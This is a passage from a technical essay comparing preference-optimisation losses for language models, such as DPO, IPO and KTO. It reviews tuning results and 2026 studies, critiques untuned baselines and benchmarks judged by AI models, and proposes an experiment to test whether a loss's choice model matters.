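| Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | 40 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | 200 | 500 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 667 | 500 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 400 | 500 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 20 | 10 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 40 | 100 |

The two columns agree to within a factor of 2.5, which is about as close as they could get in a search whose neighbouring settings were up to five times apart. Tuning therefore made DPO and IPO nearly the same loss.

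If both answers have 250 word pieces, a target gap of 500 requires the log-probability of every piece to change by 1 on average. One pass through the data may well leave most gaps far short of that. Both losses would then still be close to straight lines, so the response curve would have little effect on how far the policy moved, which would depend on the learning rate and the number of steps.

APO-Zero was slightly ahead on summaries and about two points behind elsewhere. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to the difference between pairwise losses, which compare two answers, and single-answer losses, which treat each answer separately. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all four pairwise losses beat all four single-answer losses. The single-answer losses included ones built from logarithms and squares as well as APO-Zero's sigmoid, so the results don't divide by the shape of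 the loss curve.

Another test measured the effect of pairing directly by comparing two versions of a loss that used the same score and logistic function. One applied the function to the difference between two answers' scores, and the other applied it to each answer's score alone. After each version was tuned separately, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on the mathematics tests with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the single-answer version averaged 29.2%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the two scored almost the same. In the larger model, pairing made several times as much difference as the choice between DPO's curve and IPO's.

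The proposed explanation is that single-answer losses waste capacity. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes a single-answer loss but not a pairwise one, so a model trained with a single-answer loss uses capacity to fit that amount. Differences in annotator strictness shift approval labels in the same way. Comparing KTO with DPO therefore changes both the response curve and the treatment of strictness at once.

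### Other comparisons from 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, including 20 variants of DPO with five random seeds each. Changing the loss moved results by about 1 percentage point, changing the type of training by about 10 and changing model size by about 50. The algorithms' ranking also reversed between model sizes and between tasks. But the preference data were synthetic, and if the labelling process always picked the same winner from a given pair, the data contained no split votes for a response curve to describe.

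Studies that introduce a new loss tend to find larger differences, but they also change more at once. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, adds a fine-tuning term and a penalty on very improbable words in rejected answers, and removes the reference policy. It reports beating DPO on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Its DPO baseline used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO result for the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on the same preference dataset, with a tenth of that β and twice the learning rate. The two studies fine-tuned in different ways, so these settings may not transfer exactly, but an untuned baseline could account for some of *SLIME*'s reported lead.

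In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and report that their loss, RMiPO, does better than SLiC, IPO, KTO and DPO. RMiPO divides log-probabilities by length, uses no reference policy and sets a separate margin for each pair, so its lead can't be credited to a choice model.

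In their tests, DPO was very sensitive to β. A Mistral model did fairly well on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench with β = 0.01. Every other value they tried made it much worse, sometimes worse than before preference training, although the training curves looked similar. When annotators disagree, β also changes the optimum. With an 80% majority, DPO's best gap is 1.39/β, so reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times as large. Liao and colleagues are therefore wrong, in such cases, to argue that β only changes the steepness of the sigmoid and doesn't move the optimum.

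Few of these results involve human choices, since GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings and AI judges score AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and MT-Bench. At best, a win on these benchmarks shows that a loss suits the preferences of language models. The mathematics tests need no judge, but they measure correctness rather than preference.

### An experiment that would isolate the choice model

One part of the experiment needs no training. Researchers could show people three answers to each prompt, ask about all three pairs and record who made each choice. In the earlier example of two 70% majorities, the logistic curve, the normal curve and IPO's line predict 84%, 85% and 90% for the third pair. Distinguishing the line from the logistic curve would take about 300 votes on that pair, pooled over similar cases, while distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal one would take roughly 16,000. These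 estimates assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and that the first two percentages are known exactly. Researchers should pool votes only from people with similar preferences, because mixing people who disagree changes the curve.

The second part would test whether a loss produces a better policy when its curve matches the one used to generate the labels. Researchers would give every answer a known score, then draw two sets of labels for the same pairs, one from the logistic curve and one from a straight line. They would train DPO and IPO on both sets. All runs would use the same starting model, reference policy and log-ratio score, with no extra loss terms. Each loss would get its own search over β and the learning rate, with several random seeds. Researchers would then compare policies that had drifted equally far from the reference policy.

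If the choice model matters, DPO should do better on the logistic labels and IPO on the straight-line labels. If DPO outperforms IPO by the same amount on both, something other than the choice model explains the gap, perhaps how easily the optimiser handles DPO's gradients.

The same design could test the other two losses. SLiC's hinge loss would have to use log-ratio scores and drop the cross-entropy term. KTO's step-shaped curve could be tested on pairs with the sigmoid loss 1 − σ(βs), so that the test doesn't also switch to single labels. A separate test on real approval labels could compare KTO's sigmoid with the logarithmic loss, tuning the reference point for each.

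The choice of pairs would matter as much as the choice of losses. DPO and IPO can rank different answers first when the compared pairs cover the answers unevenly, as in the earlier example with four answers and three compared pairs. An experiment on such cases would test a clear prediction, provided that training continued until the gaps stopped changing.
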